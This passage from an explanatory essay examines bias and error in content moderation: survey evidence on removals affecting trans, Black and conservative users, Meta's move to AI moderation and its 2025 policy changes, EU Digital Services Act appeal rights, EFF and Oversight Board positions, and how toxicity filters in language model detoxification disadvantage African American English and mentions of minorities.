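The researchers then analysed detailed answers from 207 people in the three groups with more removals. Of the 66 trans participants, 14 described posts that a site had removed as adult content although they seemed to follow its rules, and ten described removed posts that had criticised a dominant group such as men or white people. Eleven of the 100 Black participants had lost posts about racism or racial justice. One, quoted in Haimson's summary for the newsletter *Salty*, said a site had removed an anti-racist post as hateful because it mentioned white people negatively. Among the 70 conservatives, 14 had lost posts that the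 researchers considered clear misinformation.

Haimson and colleagues conclude that sites mostly enforced their rules correctly against conservatives, while trans and Black users more often lost posts that were permitted or borderline. That conclusion depends on the researchers' judgement of posts they knew mainly from users' descriptions. They acknowledge that they are all politically liberal and that this affected the analysis.

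The percentages are also shares of people, not error rates. If a site wrongly removes one post in 1,000, someone who posts 100 times a year has about a 10% chance of losing at least one, and someone who posts 500 times has a 39% chance. A group whose members post more will report more removals even if the site treats every post alike. The survey can't isolate removals by classifiers either, because volunteer moderators made some of the removals and many participants didn't know who had made the decision.

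### Leaked findings about race and language

Platforms can measure things that a survey can't, but they don't always want to. According to press reports that Haimson and colleagues cite, Facebook's researchers found in 2019 that a proposed automated moderation system for Instagram was 50% more likely to disable the accounts of Black users than those of white users. Managers reportedly stopped the research, and the company later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias.

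The 50% figure compares all disabled accounts, whether or not the users had broken the rules, so it doesn't prove that the system made more mistakes about Black users. Checking a sample of the disabled accounts could have shown whether it did, so the reported decision to stop the research is hard to defend.

York and McSherry report that, according to documents released by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were mistakes, since deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have removed most of the Arabic content on the site. The figure is alarming either way, but it describes an old terrorism classifier and can't be used as an error rate for hate speech.

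### Meta's move to AI moderation

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would hand more enforcement to advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier tools covered about 80 languages. In an early test, the new systems caught twice as many posts soliciting sex as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against losing an account.

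Language models took over about half of Meta's human review requests in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes a *Financial Times* report. Meta aimed to raise that share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026.

In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the result was a mess. They said the systems missed nuance, especially outside English, and took down posts they should have left up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Affected users found it harder to reach anyone who could help. In *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, Heer (2026) quotes the *Guardian*'s description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

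Meta replied that in its latest tests, the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. It added that users could appeal and that the same rules applied to everyone on its platforms.

The employees and the company may both be right. Employees see the cases that go wrong but can't tell how common they are. Outside counts have a similar weakness. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns by Meta in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate rose about sixfold, but some of the rise could be because more people knew where to report a takedown. The counts also don't show which takedowns were mistakes or whether AI made the decisions.

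#### How an average can hide a group

Meta's 13% doesn't show how the remaining mistakes fall across groups. In this invented example, people and a newer system judge the same posts:

| Posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the newer system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| About trans people | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| About everything else | 900 | 720 | −20% |
| All posts | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

The system makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more on posts about trans people. Overall mistakes could also fall while mistakes in one language or under one policy rise. For example, spotting scams and judging reclaimed slurs are very different tasks, and a large improvement on scams could outweigh worse decisions on slurs in the overall count.

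The result also depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. It lists fairness among the company's tests but gives no results by group. According to The Decoder, Meta trains the models on reviewers' past decisions, so a model that copies their mistakes can still pass that comparison.

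### Should the same sentence get the same verdict?

Publishing errors by group would reveal the gaps, but people would still disagree about which gaps are unfair. For example, some people want a platform to treat "White people shouldn't be allowed to vote" and "Black people shouldn't be allowed to vote" identically. Others think the second is worse because governments have stopped Black people from voting, and that moderation should reflect this.

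Supporters of identical treatment argue that a rule against racial attacks protects each person from being demeaned for their race, whatever that race is. Users can predict how such a rule will apply, and anyone can check whether it is applied evenly by swapping the group's name in a post. A platform that weighs history must decide which groups have suffered enough to qualify for extra protection, and the answer changes from place to place. Christians are a majority in Poland and a minority in Pakistan, but a global platform may show the same post in both countries.

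Supporters of group-sensitive rules reply that the same words can harm some groups more than others. Haimson and colleagues argue that disparaging comments about Black people tend to have worse consequences than criticism of white men. In their view, Facebook's older algorithms, which treated the two alike, ended up protecting dominant groups more than marginalised ones. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, compares this with the US legal doctrine of "disparate impact", under which a rule that looks neutral can be discriminatory if it disproportionately affects a protected group.

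Some also doubt that platforms apply neutral rules evenly. In *New report finds asymmetry in social media moderation favors dominant groups*, Hendrix (2021) describes a Brennan Center for Justice report, which found that companies often removed marginalised groups' posts en masse but gave powerful users milder penalties such as warning labels. Supporters of identical treatment can accept that finding and still argue that platforms should enforce the neutral rule properly.

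#### Facebook's change in 2020

A platform can have the same rule for every group and still put more effort into finding attacks on some groups than on others. In December 2020, the *Washington Post* reported that Facebook was reworking its software to prioritize finding attacks on groups such as Black people, Muslims, Jews and LGBTQ people. Attacks on white people or men still broke the rules, and users could report them, but the software would no longer delete them automatically.

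Giving attacks on some groups higher priority for review is easier to defend than having a different rule for each group. Reviewers have limited time, and a platform that already ranks posts by likely harm has reason to consider which attacks are most likely to lead to violence or drive people away. But a rarely enforced rule gives little protection, so someone who believes in identical treatment has grounds to object to unequal priorities too.

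Extra protection can also hurt the people it is for. Suppose a platform considers missed attacks on Muslims especially harmful, so it flags posts about Muslims that its classifier scores above 0.2, but flags posts about Christians only above 0.5. It will catch more attacks on Muslims, but also flag every harmless post about Muslims that scores between 0.2 and 0.5, including many that Muslims wrote about their own lives. The platform can catch more attacks and flag fewer harmless posts only if it uses a classifier that is better at telling them apart.

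#### Meta's changes in January 2025

Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* reports that in January 2025 Meta dropped restrictions on some criticism of immigrants, women and transgender people. The company also limited its automated scanning to severe violations, such as those involving drugs and terrorism, and waited for user reports before acting on lesser ones.

Meta presented this as a correction, saying that its systems had removed too many harmless posts and that people should be able to say on its platforms what politicians say on television or in Congress. This argument is serious because immigration and gender identity are subjects of legislation, and people can't debate a law freely if they may lose their account over a clumsy sentence. Wrongful removals also affect the groups the rules protect, as trans and Black participants in Haimson and colleagues' survey reported.

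However, the new rules didn't treat all groups alike. Meta's revised hateful conduct policy made an exception for allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, but not for those based on race or religion. According to Platformer's *A few more words about the Simo situation*, guidance for moderators listed "A trans person isn't a he or she, it's an it" as permitted. Calling someone "it" denies that they are a person, and people can argue about trans people's access to sports or toilets without doing so. Those who want the same rules for every group should object to the mental illness exception as strongly as those who want rules to consider a group's vulnerability.

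Waiting for reports also moves work onto the people under attack, who must read the abuse before they can report it, and their reports may not be reviewed. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that Facebook was still not fully reviewing everything users flagged, three years after it began to rely more on automation during the pandemic.

Abuse can have worse consequences in countries where the platform has few staff who know the language. APC, a network of digital rights groups, warns in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that online abuse there can quickly become persecution offline, and that Meta's staff cuts in 2026 have weakened the teams meant to prevent it. APC points to X, where the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that derogatory terms for gay men became 58% more common under Elon Musk, and those for transgender people 62%. These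 increases suggest more abuse but don't measure it, because a count of slurs includes reclaimed and quoted ones.

Meta's figures can't show whether the 2025 changes helped more people than they harmed. A fall in wrongful removals is a gain for free expression, but a company that looks for fewer violations will also remove fewer posts by mistake. To weigh that gain against the harm, outsiders would need to know how much abuse Meta now leaves up and which groups that abuse targets.

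### What users can demand

Whichever rule a platform adopts, it can tell users what it did and let them challenge the decision. Suppose a Black woman in Belgium writes about racism on a large platform, and software removes her post as hateful. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives her several rights, shown in the table.

| Demand | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
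| Notice and reasons | The platform must explain why it removed or demoted her post and say whether it used automation (Article 17) | It need not say which words raised the score |
| Appeal | She can complain free of charge for at least six months, and software alone can't decide the complaint (Article 20) | The reviewer may make the same mistake |
| Outside review | She can take the dispute to a certified independent body (Article 21) | The platform need not accept the decision |
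| Error rates | The platform must publish indicators of its automated systems' accuracy and possible error rate (Article 15), and the largest platforms must break these down by EU language (Article 42) | It need not break them down by the group named |

The duty to explain demotion matters because people may never notice that a platform has shown their post to fewer readers, as Twitter did with tweets its model flagged. People who report a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the right to complain can help targets of abuse as well as writers. The largest platforms must also assess each year whether their systems endanger fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and non-discrimination (Article 34).

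But individual appeals can't reveal a pattern. The woman in Belgium may get her post back without learning whether the software removes posts about racism more often than others. The platform can't tell from successful appeals either. If it wrongly removes 100 posts from each of two groups, and 40 people in one group appeal but only ten in the other, it may believe it makes four times as many mistakes on the first group's posts.

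A better method is to have people check random samples of posts that mention each group, including posts that stayed up. The platform could then publish false positive and false negative rates for each group. Because hateful posts are so rare, it would need to add posts the classifier scored highly and adjust the results to account for the extra posts. It wouldn't need to know any user's race or religion. Yee and colleagues' audit shows that a company can look for unequal treatment using only the words in posts, though this misses differences in how writers who use the same words are treated.

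#### EFF's recommendations and the Oversight Board's inquiry

In July 2026, York and McSherry published eight recommendations for EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation. They want companies to:

- use automation to help human moderators, not to replace them;
- disclose when and how they use it;
- audit it regularly for bias, especially in conflict zones, in languages with little training data and among marginalised communities;
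- let users appeal, add context and get a prompt decision from a human;
- assess the effects of moderation on human rights and publish the results;
- hold outside suppliers to the same standards.

The other two recommendations are for governments, which should not force companies to automate moderation or dictate designs that favour particular opinions.

Meta's plan to have software take over much of the reviewers' work conflicts with the first recommendation. Its promise of human decisions is also narrower than the one EFF calls for. Meta says people will decide appeals against the loss of an account, but it doesn't promise a human decision on every appeal about a single post. A human decision is also worth less if the reviewer has only seconds for each case and no context.

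The Oversight Board opened an inquiry into the same systems on 1 October 2026. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists possible benefits of large language models, including fewer wrongful removals, clearer explanations and less disturbing work for reviewers. The risks it lists include bias, invented information and trouble with sarcasm and coded language. The Board has asked the public how these models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a case to a person, and how to audit them. It plans to publish guidance for the industry.

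The Oversight Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may be able to examine what outsiders can't. It has already said, in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, that companies should continually test automated moderation on the users most at risk. Results of such tests on Meta's system would be far better evidence about fairness than the 13% average, but readers could check them only if Meta allowed the Board to publish the data.

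### When classifiers filter text for language models

The same toxicity classifiers can also affect people who never post on a platform that uses them, because developers have used the classifiers and the datasets behind them to make language models less offensive. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects GPT-2, an early language model, using comments that Jigsaw had collected and labelled for toxicity.

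They compared several methods. DAPT trains the model further on harmless comments. PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to steer each word as the model writes, and GeDi does the same with a second, smaller language model. The table shows perplexity on harmless tweets, a measure of how poorly a model predicts them.

| Model | White-aligned English | African American English | Tweets naming a minority |
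|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 62 | 193 | 129 |
| DAPT | 156 | 540 | 425 |
| PPLM | 133 | 425 | 555 |
| GeDi | 95 | 328 | 384 |

Every method made the model worse at predicting harmless text, especially tweets that named a minority. Perplexity rose by a factor of 3 to 4 for those tweets, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 for white-aligned English. The proportional increase for African American English was only slightly larger than for white-aligned English, but the model was already much worse at predicting that dialect. Stronger settings widened the gap between the two dialects, and with GeDi at its strongest, perplexity was almost 400 times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English.

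Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to biased labels and samples in toxicity datasets, from which a model learns to avoid the dialect and mentions of minorities along with toxicity. They cite Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

GPT-2 is long obsolete, and these experiments don't show how much today's methods harm current models. But the filters that Stranisci and colleagues audited more recently also flagged many harmless sentences in web text. If a developer's filter deletes a trans woman's blog from a training set, the developer doesn't notify her, explain why or let her appeal.
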